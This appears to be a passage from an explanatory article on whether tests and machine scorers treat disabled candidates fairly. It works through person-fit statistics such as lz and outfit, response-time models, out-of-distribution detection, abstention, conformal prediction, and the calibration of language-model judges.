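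In practice the employer would rarely have even these figures, so a buyer should take "passes the four-fifths rule" to cover only race and sex unless the vendor can show which disabled people it counted, how many, and how it identified them.

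## Detecting misfit in one person's answers

Group comparisons can't help a candidate whose group is too small to analyse or whose disability nobody has recorded. Psychometricians can also measure person fit, which is how well one person's pattern of answers agrees with the model used to score it. This doesn't require a diagnosis. A candidate who misses several easy questions and gets several hard ones right fits the model badly, and her score may not mean what the same score means for other people.

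Perkins and Engelhard call this "differential person functioning", by analogy with DIF. Test makers can rewrite a question that works badly, but they have no equivalent fix for a person whose answers don't fit the scoring model. According to *Validity, Model-Data Fit, and Person Response Functions in Educational Assessment* (Walker, 2016), the makers of most educational tests do not check whether the model fits each individual.

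### The Rasch model

To call a pattern of answers odd, an analyst needs a model of what to expect. The simplest one in wide use is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It puts people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale:

Chance of a right answer = e^(ability − difficulty) ÷ (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

The same thing in terms of odds is:

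ln(chance right ÷ chance wrong) = ability − difficulty

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. Her chance rises to 73 percent if her ability is one logit higher and falls to 27 percent if it is one logit lower.

The model assumes that ability is the only thing about a person that affects her chance of answering correctly, and that one answer does not influence another. Under the model, two people who take the same questions and get the same total receive the same ability estimate, whichever questions they got right. The usual estimate is the ability at which the expected total equals the actual total.

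### The lz statistic, worked for two people

Suppose Nadia and Owen each get six of eight questions right. Both then have an estimated ability of 1.00, so the chances in the table, which add up to six, apply to each of them.

| Question | Difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.94 | 95% | Right | Right |
| 2 | −1.20 | 90% | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | −0.73 | 85% | Right | Right |
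| 4 | −0.39 | 80% | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | −0.10 | 75% | Right | Right |
| 6 | 0.15 | 70% | Right | Right |
| 7 | 0.38 | 65% | Wrong | Right |
| 8 | 1.41 | 40% | Wrong | Right |

Nadia missed the two hardest questions. Owen got those right but missed two that he should have found easy.

The most popular measure of person fit is lz, which Fritz Drasgow and his colleagues introduced in 1985. The analyst first works out how likely the whole pattern was. Multiplying eight chances gives a very small number, so analysts add their logarithms instead:

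Log-likelihood = sum of ln(p) for right answers + sum of ln(1 − p) for wrong answers

Here p is the chance of a right answer. Nadia's log-likelihood is −2.75. Owen's is ln 0.95 + ln 0.10 + ln 0.85 + ln 0.20 + ln 0.75 + ln 0.70 + ln 0.65 + ln 0.40, or −6.12. His pattern was about 29 times less likely than hers.

The analyst then needs to know what log-likelihood to expect from someone of this ability, and how much it normally varies:

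Expected value = sum of [p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)] = −3.94

Variance = sum of p × (1 − p) × [ln(p ÷ (1 − p))]² = 2.04

Finally, lz expresses the gap between the actual and expected values in standard deviations:

lz = (log-likelihood − expected value) ÷ √variance

The standard deviation is √2.04, or 1.43, so lz is about 0.8 for Nadia and −1.52 for Owen. A large negative value indicates misfit. If lz followed the normal curve, 5 percent of people who fit the model would score below −1.645 by chance, so an analyst using that cut-off would not flag Owen's answers.

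### Correcting for an estimated ability

The analyst has to estimate Owen's true ability from the same answers she is checking. If someone happens to miss one more easy question than expected, his ability estimate falls, which makes the miss look less surprising. Because the estimate shifts to fit the answers, lz varies less than the normal curve assumes. *Asymptotically Corrected Person Fit Statistics for Multidimensional Constructs* (Hong, Lin and Cheng, 2021) explains that analysts who ignore this classify too many people as fitting the model.

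The statistician Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, shows that it amounts to one subtraction from the variance. For the Rasch model, it is:

Corrected variance = variance − [sum of p × (1 − p) × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))]² ÷ sum of p × (1 − p)

For these eight questions, the corrected variance is 2.04 − 1.13 = 0.91, and the standard deviation falls from 1.43 to 0.95. Owen's result becomes −2.28, so he now fails the check. The correction is this large because most of the questions were easy for him. If their difficulties had been spread evenly above and below his ability, the subtracted term would have been zero.

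But −2.28 makes Owen's answers look more unusual than they are. On a short test, the statistic has a longer tail on the negative side than the normal curve, so the usual cut-offs flag too many people. There are only 28 ways to get six out of eight questions right, so the exact probability is easy to calculate. Seven of the 28 are at least as unlikely as Owen's, and together they account for 2.7 percent of the people who get six right. The normal curve would give 6.4 percent for the original lz and 1.1 percent for Snijders's version.

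Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, combined Snijders's correction with three different adjustments for the long tail. The one they recommend for cut-offs stricter than 10 percent is:

Adjusted value = corrected lz − skewness × (corrected lz² − 1) ÷ 12

The skewness here is −0.76, which moves Owen's value from −2.28 to −2.02. The normal curve then gives 2.2 percent, much closer to the exact answer.

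Some textbooks and software also adjust the expected value when they use certain ability estimates. Sinharay's paper, which he reissued in October 2026 with an error corrected, shows that this adjustment is unnecessary and can cause too many false alarms on short tests. With the cut-off set for 1 percent false alarms, a widely used program flagged 1.6 percent of people whose answers fit the model on a 12-question test, compared with 1.2 percent without the adjustment.

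Other researchers have extended the correction to more complicated tests. Hong and colleagues cover questionnaires that measure several traits and mix different types of question, as many personality tests in hiring do. Lin, Jiang and colleagues, in *Asymptotically Correct Person Fit Z-Statistics for the Rasch Testlet Model*, cover tests in which several questions share a passage or picture. Their model allows each person to do better or worse on a given passage than her general ability would suggest. This is realistic, but it could hide a barrier. If a blind candidate does badly on every question about one diagram, the model may count this as ordinary variation unless the drop is unusually large.

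### How often it finds a problem

The table combines two sets of simulations, both with the cut-off set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The first two rows come from Sinharay, who simulated people who fit the model. The others come from Gorney and colleagues, who simulated people who guessed on the easiest sixth of the questions, with a 20 percent chance of getting each one right, and people who had seen the hardest sixth beforehand.

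| People flagged | 12 questions | 36 questions | 72 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misfit, with the adjusted expected value | 5.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| No misfit, without that adjustment | 4.2% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Guessed on easy questions, original lz | 23.3% | 57.5% | 77.2% |
| Guessed on easy questions, 2024 version | 31.8% | 63.5% | 81.8% |
| Had seen hard questions, original lz | 12.8% | 32.5% | 54.9% |
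| Had seen hard questions, 2024 version | 21.1% | 48.8% | 74.9% |

Guessing on easy questions is similar to what happens when a candidate cannot use some of the questions, although neither kind of misfit was meant to represent disability. On a 12-question test, the best version misses about two-thirds of the people who guess this way. If 20 of 1,000 candidates did so on a 36-question test, it would find about 13 of them and flag nearly 50 others. A real barrier would probably be harder to find, since it would rarely affect exactly the easiest questions. Gorney and colleagues describe their conditions as extreme.

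Detection also depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. In *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007) simulated a 121-question test and gave weak candidates full marks on 18 questions chosen at random. When the questions ranged from very easy to very hard, lz flagged 86 percent of candidates with an ability of −2. When all the questions were easy, with difficulties between −2.7 and −2, it flagged 0.4 percent, well below the 5 percent false-alarm rate. These candidates would probably have got the easy questions right anyway, so the extra right answers made their pattern look more normal. The researchers used each candidate's true ability, which examiners don't know in a real test.

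The formula shows why the spread matters. When a person has a 50 percent chance on every question, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) is always zero, every pattern of answers is equally likely, and lz cannot detect misfit. This is a particular problem for adaptive tests, because the software tries to choose questions close to each person's level.

The formula also does not account for the order of the questions. If all 50 questions in the history test were equally difficult, the student with low vision, who ran out of time before the last 20, would have the same lz as someone whose 24 right answers were scattered through the test. But someone with a 48 percent chance of answering each question correctly would miss all of the last 20 only about twice in a million tests.

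An examiner who suspects a specific problem should therefore test for it directly, for example by comparing a person's results in the first and second halves of the test. Sinharay points out that a more specific statistic can be more powerful when the analyst knows what kind of misfit to expect. Abedi, Leon and Kao (2008) compared groups taking reading tests in this way. In two states, ninth-graders with disabilities did worse in the second half of each part of the test than their first-half results would predict, but third-graders did not.

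### Person fit among students with special needs

Most research on person fit is about cheating and carelessness. *Testing Students with Special Educational Needs in Large-Scale Assessments* (Pohl, Südkamp and colleagues, 2016), one of the few studies of disabled test takers, examined 401 German ninth-graders at special schools for students with general learning disabilities. The researchers took the difficulty of each reading-test question from the results of 13,897 students in general education, then checked how well each special-school student's answers fitted those difficulties.

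Pohl and colleagues used a simpler measure than lz, called outfit. For each question, the analyst squares the gap between the answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and p, the chance of a right answer, then divides by p × (1 − p). Outfit is the average of these results over all the questions, and a value of about 1 is normal. Nadia's is 0.48 and Owen's is 2.00, mostly because he missed question 2. Pohl and colleagues treated values above 1.5 as a problem and values above 2 as serious, though they acknowledge that such limits are partly arbitrary.

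Outfit was above 1.5 for 77 of the 401 students (19.2 percent), and above 2 for 20 of them. So the scoring model described most of these students' answers reasonably well, even though the test did not work properly for the group as a whole. An examiner who rejected every score from a special school would discard many scores based on answers that fit the model. However, some of the 77 students may have exceeded 1.5 by chance, and a good fit does not prove that a student's score is right.

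About 5 percent of the students also seemed to be answering at random, but unanswered questions were much more common. A statistical model divided the students into two groups. In the larger one, which had 215 students, an average of 27 percent of the questions were never reached. These students also skipped about 20 percent of the questions that asked them to match items in two lists, compared with 4 percent in the other group. They skipped fewer of the simple multiple-choice questions, so their difficulty may have been partly with the format.

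Pohl and colleagues randomly assigned about half the students to a shorter test. Of those students, 43 percent fell into the group with many unanswered questions, compared with 64 percent of those who took the full test. Person fit was about the same on both versions. The shorter test helped students answer more of the questions, but an examiner looking only at outfit would not have noticed.

Other tests may suit similar students better. *The Longitudinal Measurement of Reasoning Abilities in Students With Special Educational Needs* reports that the questions in a reasoning test fitted the Rasch model well among special-school students. That result is about the questions, so individual students' answers could still fit the model badly.

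### Why misfit does not reveal its cause

Owen may be colour-blind, and questions 2 and 4 may have used colour-coded charts. Or he may have rushed the early questions, or a friend may have told him the answers to the last two. His eight answers and his lz would be the same in all three cases.

Researchers use the statistic to detect different things. Sinharay describes person fit as a way to detect test fraud. *Careless responding detection revisited* treats a low lz as a sign that someone answered a questionnaire carelessly. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* mentions guessing, cheating and taking a different approach to the questions as possible causes of misfit on a mathematics test. According to *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, lz is most sensitive to random answers and less sensitive to other unusual patterns,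 such as choosing the same option every time. Even so, an analyst can't infer random guessing from a low value.

Gorney and colleagues' data from a real licensing examination show how much misfit can go unexplained. After its own investigation, the testing programme had identified 48 of 1,644 candidates as likely cheats. With the cut-off set for 1 percent false alarms, the statistic the researchers recommend flagged 13 of the 48. It also flagged 11.5 percent of the other 1,596 candidates, about 184 people, when chance would account for about 16.

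Some of the 184 may have been cheats whom the investigation missed. Others may have been ill, misread a section or struggled with the format. The Rasch model may also have caused some of the flags, because it doesn't account for lucky guesses. Only about 7 percent of the flagged candidates were people the programme had identified as likely cheats, so a flag here is weak evidence of cheating, as it is in exam monitoring.

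### A barrier that affects every question equally

Owen's misfit was at least visible, because something went wrong on two questions and not on the others. Suppose instead that a candidate called Grace has low vision, and that small print makes every question harder for her by the same amount, d. The Rasch model for Grace becomes:

ln(chance right ÷ chance wrong) = ability − (difficulty + d)

Moving the bracket gives:

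ln(chance right ÷ chance wrong) = (ability − d) − difficulty

This is the same equation as for someone with no barrier whose ability is lower by d. If Grace's true ability is 2 and the small print lowers her performance by one logit, she has the same chance of answering each question correctly as Nadia and Owen would if their true ability were 1. She would average seven right out of eight in a format she could read, but she averages six in small print.

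Because Grace has the same chance of answering each question correctly as a less able person without a barrier, she is also equally likely to produce any given pattern of answers. Any statistic calculated from those answers will therefore flag both of them exactly as often. If the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, she has a 5 percent chance of being flagged. Adding questions only makes the examiner more confident in the wrong estimate. Going from eight questions to 80 similar ones reduces the standard error of Grace's ability estimate from about 0.9 to about 0.3, but the estimate settles near 1 instead of her true ability of 2.

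The same argument applies to models that also allow for guessing, or for some questions separating strong and weak candidates more sharply than others, as long as the barrier works like a fixed increase in difficulty. DIF methods have the same problem at the group level when a whole test is biased.

A real barrier is unlikely to be perfectly uniform. Small print costs more on a long question than on a short one, so each question's d can be split into the average barrier and a difference from that average:

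ln(chance right ÷ chance wrong) = (ability − average barrier) − difficulty − difference from the average

Person-fit statistics can detect a barrier only if it affects some questions more than others, because the ability estimate absorbs its average effect. A barrier that makes every question one logit harder for a candidate lowers the estimate by one logit and causes no misfit. One that makes half of the questions two logits harder and doesn't affect the rest has the same average effect, but an analyst has some chance of detecting it. The statistics can therefore miss even a very large barrier if its effect is uniform. A vendor that reports good person fit for disabled candidates has ruled out some problems, but all their scores could still be too low.

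### Evidence from outside the answers

To distinguish Grace from a less able candidate, an examiner needs to know more than which questions she got right. One useful piece of information is the time she spent on each question, which computer-based tests usually record already.

In 2006, the Dutch psychometrician Wim van der Linden published a model of response times that resembles the Rasch model:

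ln(time) = time the question demands − person's speed + error

This has the same limitation. If small print makes Grace take 50 percent longer on every question, that adds ln 1.5, or 0.41, to the logarithm of each of her times, just as if she were a slower worker. So her total time and average speed cannot show that the print is the problem.

The examiner can learn more by comparing response times with a specific feature of the questions, such as their length. Suppose candidates typically need 30 seconds to think about a question and 0.3 seconds to read each word, while Grace needs the same thinking time but 0.9 seconds a word. She takes 48 seconds instead of 36 on a 20-word question, and 138 instead of 66 on a 120-word question. Her extra time grows with the amount of text, which suggests that she is slow at reading rather than at science. A candidate working in a second language might show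 the same pattern, but if the test is not supposed to measure reading, he has an access problem too.

Response times can also narrow down the reasons for an odd pattern like Owen's. Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong showed in 2005 that very fast answers on a computer-based test were right about as often as blind guesses. If Owen answered question 2 in three seconds, he probably didn't try to solve it. If he spent three minutes on it and only one minute on a harder question without a chart, the chart may have caused the difficulty.

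Gorney and colleagues note that researchers have extended standardised person-fit statistics to response times. Examiners should be careful about applying the norms for these statistics to disabled candidates, because someone who uses a screen reader or takes rest breaks may have unusual times for reasons unrelated to effort or honesty.

Testing in a second format gives more direct evidence. If Grace answers some questions in small print and equally difficult ones in large print, the gap between her two ability estimates estimates d. But this method takes many questions. Suppose she has a 38 percent chance on each small-print question and a 62 percent chance on each large-print one, a difference of one logit. With 20 questions in each format, she would average about five more right answers in large print. A person with an even chance on every question would get at least five more right in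 large print about 8 percent of the time, just by chance. The examiner would need more than 50 questions in each format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting Grace's barrier at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Most examiners can't test one person for that long, so they usually have to combine a short comparison with other records, such as the degree and paralegal work that helped Terri Brookes win her case. But if Grace's school also tested her in small print, her earlier marks will be consistent with the new score and make it look more trustworthy than it is.

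The examiner can also ask the candidate what happened. Sinharay recommends follow-up interviews, among other evidence, before treating misfit as fraud. In a 2008 study of a questionnaire about how children see themselves, Rob Meijer and his colleagues used person-fit statistics to find children with unusual answer patterns, then used interviews to look for the reasons, which the statistics could not show. Teachers' accounts suggested that some of these children had not understood the questions or did not yet have a clear view of themselves.

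Candidates do not always know what went wrong. Grace can say that the print was too small, but Owen may not realise that the charts used colours he cannot distinguish. Specific questions, such as whether any charts were hard to read, will help him more than a general invitation to report problems. Examiners should ask everyone such questions, because they will usually miss Grace if they ask only the people whose answers fit badly.

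## Whether machine scorers can recognise people they cannot judge

A person-fit statistic uses only the record of which questions someone got right. A speech scorer or a language model uses much more, including every pause in Ruth's recording and every line of Daniel's cover letter, so its developers might hope to build in a warning for people it cannot judge.

Such a warning could indicate three different problems. The input may be unusual, like a recording with far more silence than any in the training data. The prediction may be uncertain, as when a scorer estimates a 52 percent chance that an answer deserves a pass. Or a design assumption may have failed, so the score means something different for this person than for others. Ruth's employer most needs to know about the failed assumption, but the established methods detect unusual inputs and uncertain predictions.

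A little probability shows why that matters. Developers train a scorer on pairs of an input, such as the features of a recording, and a result, such as the mark the answer deserves:

Chance of an input and a result together = chance of the input × chance of the result given the input

*Position* (2026), a paper on how models represent uncertainty, separates changes in the inputs from changes in the link between input and result. A very slow recording is an unusual input. If slow speech usually goes with weak answers but doesn't in Ruth's case, the link is different for her. Software can't check the link from the input alone, because the deserved mark is what it has to estimate. It must treat two applicants with identical features the same way, whatever made them pause. Grace's small print caused the same difficulty, since her answers looked like those of a less able candidate.

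### Unusual inputs

Researchers call the detection of unusual inputs out-of-distribution detection. One common method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case lies from the average of the training data:

Squared distance = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the person's list of features, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations from their averages, the squared distance is the sum of their squares. For Ruth's invented interview scorer, that gives 1² + (−3)² + 0² = 10. If the features follow the normal curve, 5 percent of ordinary applicants have a squared distance above 7.8, so a detector with that threshold would flag her.

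| Applicant | Content | Pace | Gaze | Squared distance | Flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +1 | −3 | 0 | 10 | Yes | 46 |
| Someone with a milder stammer | +1 | −2 | 0 | 5 | No | 49 |
| A fluent applicant with outstanding answers | +3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | Yes | 65 |

The detector also flags the outstanding applicant, whose score is probably right. It misses the person with the milder stammer, who scores just below the 50 needed for a callback but would have scored 55 at an average pace.

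Neural networks learn their own features, which may not include those needed to recognise unfamiliar cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out photographs of dogs. The method scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that separate them. A speech scorer whose training never required it to distinguish a stammer from ordinary hesitation may also lack the features to do so.

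Li and colleagues improved detection of unusual images by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful features. However, they needed examples of the unusual images to find those features, and the best set for one kind of image made detection of other kinds worse. By analogy, a vendor that tunes its detector on stammered speech should not assume it will also work on slurred speech.

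Essay scorers have long had a simpler safeguard. ETS's e-rater program attaches advisory flags to atypical essays, such as those that are off topic or very repetitive. In *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016) found that some flags detected essays the machine was likely to score differently from human raters more consistently than others did. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) describes a flag for fluent, computer-generated nonsense. These flags would not help a student with dyslexia who used only words she could spell, because her essay would be coherent, on topic and of ordinary length.

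Even when a scorer reacts to something odd, it may simply give a low mark. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), a scorer based on a language model often gave off-topic answers the lowest possible score. That score is reasonable if a student ignored the question, but not if her screen reader skipped half of it.

### Uncertain predictions

In selective prediction, a system gives a result only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and abstains otherwise. For a choice between two results, such as pass and fail, a common measure is:

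Confidence = ½ × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the probability the model gives to its preferred result. Confidence is 0 when p is 50 percent, 1.10 when p is 90 percent and 2.30 when p is 99 percent. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) sets out the two quantities that developers trade against each other, which for simple right-or-wrong results are:

Coverage = results given ÷ all cases

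Selective risk = wrong results given ÷ results given

If a system scores 800 of 1,000 applicants and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 80 percent and its selective risk is 5 percent.

A scorer can make a confident prediction about someone even when its assumptions don't hold for that person. Suppose Tom has Parkinson's disease, which has flattened his voice, and an employer's software scores applicants for enthusiasm. In the training data, human raters gave low marks to 95 percent of flat-voiced answers, so the software gives Tom a low mark with 95 percent confidence. Flat voices are fairly common, so his recording isn't unusual either. The 95 percent is an accurate estimate of how likely raters would be to give Tom a low mark, but the employer can't tell from it whether he is enthusiastic.

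### Abstention and gaps between groups

Abstention can also make a scorer worse for the people it already serves badly. Here are invented results for 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom stammer.

| Group | Abstention | Applicants scored | Scored correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | No | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| Everyone else | Yes | 760 | 741 | 97.5% |
| People who stammer | No | 50 | 30 | 60% |
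| People who stammer | Yes | 40 | 22 | 55% |

The scorer abstains on a fifth of each group, and overall accuracy rises from 88.5 to 95.4 percent. But among people who stammer, most of the results it withholds are correct, and most of the mistakes it keeps were scored with confidence. The accuracy gap between the groups grows from 30 to 42.5 points.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They used five datasets in which a model could learn a shortcut that worked for most cases but failed for one group. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often already have a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays may rely on the tube and miss untreated patients.

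Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent in the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next worst. On CelebA, where the model predicts hair colour from photographs, abstaining lowered accuracy in the worst-served group. The models did considerably worse for the worst-served group than hypothetical models that made as many correct and incorrect predictions but spread them across the groups at random.

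Jones and colleagues largely avoided the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before giving them the option to abstain. That requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and employers rarely know this for disability.

A system may also abstain more often on people from under-represented groups, because predictive uncertainty tends to be concentrated in those groups, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025). A disabled applicant might welcome a human assessor, but not if the review takes three weeks while other applicants get their results the same day. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also finds that abstention based on confidence disadvantages small subgroups. It proposes abstaining only when the data contain enough evidence to reject every consistent prediction for a subgroup.

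An auditor could require equal coverage, meaning that the system abstains equally often on each group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that coverage is equal at every threshold only if confidence is statistically independent of group. It also points out that equal coverage does not mean equal accuracy. In the invented example, coverage is 80 percent in both groups, yet nearly half of the scores given to people who stammer are wrong.

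### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible marks instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right mark. *Beyond the Score* (2025) applies the method to essays. The developer first trains a scorer that gives a probability to each mark, then takes further essays with known marks, called the calibration set, and calculates for each:

Strangeness = 1 − probability the scorer gave to the correct mark

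Suppose nine calibration essays have strangeness values of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90, and the developer wants the set of possible marks to contain the correct one at least 80 percent of the time. The standard rule takes the value in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.65. For a new essay, the set then includes every mark with a probability of at least 0.35. If the scorer gives a probability of 0.45 to a mark of 3 and 0.38 to a mark of 4, the set is {3, 4}. An examiner could send essays with wide sets to a human marker.

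The guarantee assumes that the new essay comes from the same population as the calibration essays, and it applies only on average across all candidates. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the guarantee can hold even if all the errors fall in one group. If 5 percent of candidates are deaf and their sets never contain the right mark, the overall rate is still 90 percent as long as everyone else's sets contain it 94.7 percent of the time.

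*With Malice Towards None* (2019) proposed guaranteeing the same minimum rate for each protected group. The simplest way is to calibrate each group separately, but this is unreliable for small groups. With 50 calibration recordings from people who stammer and a target of 90 percent, the group's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 81 to 97 percent, depending on which 50 people the developer recruited. With fewer than nine recordings, the scorer can meet the guarantee only by returning a set that contains every possible mark. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups, such as people who are deaf and people who are dyslexic, some of whom are both, but the developer still has to specify the groups in advance.

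Conformal prediction can guarantee how often its ranges contain the true score across a group, but it can't guarantee this for each individual without further assumptions, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports from earlier proofs. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) shows that, even within a group, the ranges can contain the true value less often for people whose true values are extreme. Among deaf candidates taking a test, these people might be the strongest.

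A deeper limitation is that the "correct mark" in the calibration set is whatever human raters gave. If they took a mark off for stammering, the prediction sets will reliably contain the reduced mark. Calibrating people who stammer as a separate group would reproduce the raters' error more precisely.

### Confident errors about speech

Speech recognisers can sometimes detect their own bad transcripts. *Analysis and Tuning of a Voice Assistant System for Dysfluent Speech* (2021) reports that a voice assistant's error rate was more than three times as high on stammered speech as on fluent speech. It also describes a model that worked well at predicting which transcripts would be poor. An employer could use such predictions to have a person transcribe those recordings instead.

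Predicting a poor transcript is easier than finding the wrong word in a plausible one. Many systems estimate uncertainty from entropy, which is high when the recogniser spreads its probability over several words:

Entropy = −sum of p × ln(p)

If a recogniser gives two words a 50 percent chance each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives 98 percent to the wrong word and 2 percent to the right one, the entropy is only 0.10. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that modern recognisers are often overconfident and uses an adjusted form of entropy to compensate.

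Combining the word-level figures into one score can also hide a word with low confidence. The same study considers correcting a sentence only when its overall confidence, the geometric mean of the figures for each word, is too low. If nine words in a sentence have a confidence of 0.98 and one has 0.30, the geometric mean is 0.87, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would leave the sentence uncorrected. Checking each word against the threshold would catch the low-confidence word, but it would still miss any error that the recogniser had given high confidence.

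Whisper also smooths over disordered speech other than stammering. *WhisperD* (2025) reports that Whisper corrected the grammar of people with dementia, produced no transcript when one spoke very quietly, and invented words when it could not interpret the recording. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts contained invented material, roughly 38 percent of which was potentially harmful or misleading. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses.

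If 5,000 applicants each record five answers, about 250 transcripts would contain invented material at a 1 percent rate. Ruth's long blocks make her more likely to have such a transcript. A later program that receives only the transcript would detect nothing unusual, because the invented words are fluent and often fit the context.

### Language models as judges

A language model can state its confidence in words or numbers, but these statements are useful only if they are calibrated. Among judgements a model makes with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent should be right. Researchers summarise the gap as the expected calibration error:

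Expected calibration error = average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of judgements

Suppose a model makes 100 judgements at 90 percent confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60 percent, of which 55 are right. It is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and 5 in the second, or 12.5 on average. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes overconfidence as a known problem and proposes estimating confidence from the model's internal activity instead of its own statements. Someone who uses a model through a vendor usually can't do this. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) says that studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another, so an employer should not assume that a correction developed on essays applies to interviews.

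When language models marked real coursework, their stated confidence was almost useless for predicting the size of their errors. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The correlations between the models' confidence and the size of their errors were −0.001, 0.049 and 0.113. If the confidence figures were useful, they would fall as errors grew, and the correlations would be clearly negative.

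Asking a model to mark the same work again did not reveal the errors either. Claude's repeated marks typically varied by 0.05 of a mark out of 100, but they differed from the human marks by an average of 7.4. All three models marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low, so averaging their marks did not remove the error. A system that abstains only when models disagree would have missed these shared errors. Human markers also disagree with one another, so some of the 7.4-mark difference may be due to human error.

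Asking a machine scorer specific questions about the evidence seems to work better than asking for a general confidence figure. In *What a difference two years make*, Kortemeyer (2026) had GPT-6 Astra mark 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams and flag parts for human review, for reasons such as illegible writing, conflicting answers or an ambiguous rule in the marking scheme. Human marks explained 93.7 percent of the variation in the model's totals. After he removed the flagged parts, which left 62.8 percent of the marking decisions, human marks explained 98 percent.

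This is good evidence that a strong recent model can find work that is hard to mark. It might well refer the work of a student with a tremor to a human marker because of her handwriting, but it would have no such reason to flag the work of a student who left out steps because writing them hurt. Kortemeyer also observes that a valid but unusual solution need not fit the pattern of the rest of the class. This limits an earlier version of the system, which looked for departures from that pattern.

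Models vary greatly in how often they use an option to abstain. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) let models that judge answers about images reply "N/A". On one kind of damaged input, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so nearly half the time, but LLaVA-Critic seldom did. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge abstained on only 28 of 3,414 items. For a criterion about recovering from errors, it abstained on some conversations and wrongly answered "No" on the other eight.

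*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that when a model must give a verdict on a case with no clear answer, the verdict hides the uncertainty and gives people no reason to reconsider the criteria. An employer that doesn't let its model abstain will therefore not learn which criteria cause trouble.

The most relevant proposal for interviews, in Alsayed's *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), is a system that classifies the evidence for each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. An applicant who describes shouting at a customer has given negative evidence about handling complaints, while one who ran out of time has given insufficient evidence. Many scoring systems would give both a low mark. Alsayed's system defers unless it finds some negative evidence, or positive evidence on all three criteria.

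Alsayed tested four versions on 216 invented answers. A version that used these categories decided 92.6 percent of the answers and disagreed with the reference judgement in 4.5 percent of its decisions. Disagreements were most common on answers meant to contain too little evidence. Adding two more checks, including one for whether decisions stayed the same when answers were reworded, reduced the share of answers decided to 85.2 percent and disagreement to 3.8 percent. The consistency check deferred 11 further answers, but the decisions on 10 of them had agreed with the reference judgement.

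AI produced most of the reference judgements, and the study included no real applicants and did not compare groups. The study's distinction would still help Ruth, whose 160 words may not cover every criterion. But the system can't determine why the evidence is missing, and it would accept a fluent transcript containing words she never said.

### Whether a judge questions its rubric

To notice a failed design assumption, a model has to doubt the instructions it is following. Most tests of judges check only that irrelevant changes leave the verdict alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured two properties:

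Invariance = share of verdicts that stay the same after an irrelevant edit

Sensitivity = share of verdicts that change after an edit that alters the right answer

Researchers asked seven models whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, then edited the claims. An irrelevant edit might reorder a sentence, while a relevant one might turn a result in one river basin into a claim about all basins. When the researchers set each model's cut-off so that invariance to irrelevant edits was at least 0.90, average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity to relevant edits was only 0.319. A judge can therefore be very consistent and still miss most changes in what it is supposed to measure.

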